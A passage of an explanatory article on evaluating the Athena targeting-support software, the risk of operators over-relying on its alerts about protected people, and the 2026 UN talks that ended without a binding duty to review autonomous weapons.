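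The project is also not an independent test of the tools. The company began its work in 2018, before the workshop, and some of the methods it tried became part of the workshop report. Since the tools were developed partly on Athena, it is not surprising that they suited it. A better test would give them to another company with a different kind of system and ask people outside both projects to judge the result.

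The most important missing evidence is about how operators use the software, which could determine whether it reduces or increases deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 protected people appear in a series of scenes. An operator working alone recognises 95 of them, and the software recognises 90. If the operator keeps looking as carefully as before, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, together they will miss about one person in 200. If she stops looking and waits for the software's alerts, she will miss ten in 100, twice as many as she missed alone.

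An operator might also assume that a target is lawful because there is no alert, when this means only that the software has not recognised anyone protected. Roberson and colleagues acknowledge the need to train operators when to trust the system and when to check for themselves. They also say that Australia's defence science organisation is evaluating how people perform with it. This is a good step, but the same organisation helped to run the workshop, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

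The project does not seem to have been part of a general requirement, and in Australia the experts with the most to say about objectives have the least power over whether a weapon enters service. Roberson and colleagues argue that wider use of methods like the project's will need mandates, for example in the rules for buying and testing equipment. Otherwise, a company less interested in ethics could skip the workshops and still try to pass the weapon review.

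### The UN talks

International rules could give states a common duty to test and review autonomous weapons, but they don't yet. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without adopting such a duty. Its main result was a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but not on whether it should be binding.

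In the meantime, states that have joined the first Additional Protocol must still review their new weapons, but the conference did not specify how many tests to run, when to repeat a review or whom to consult about objectives.

The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A proposal from seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, to start formal negotiations on a binding instrument also failed.

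Supporters of a treaty have some reason for hope. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where one country can't block a resolution, had supported a call for negotiations. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a majority could agree on strict reviews without changing how the main military powers approve their weapons.

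If the experts include a duty of review, they will have to decide when an updated system counts as a new weapon. The American test of a substantial difference and Athena's six-monthly schedule would work well together, since scheduled reviews catch gradual changes that nobody reported. The experts could also require each state to record a weapon's objectives and name the person who approved them, without making the exact thresholds public.

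States would then need a way to check whether others were complying. Nakamitsu was disappointed that disputes over procedure had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules.
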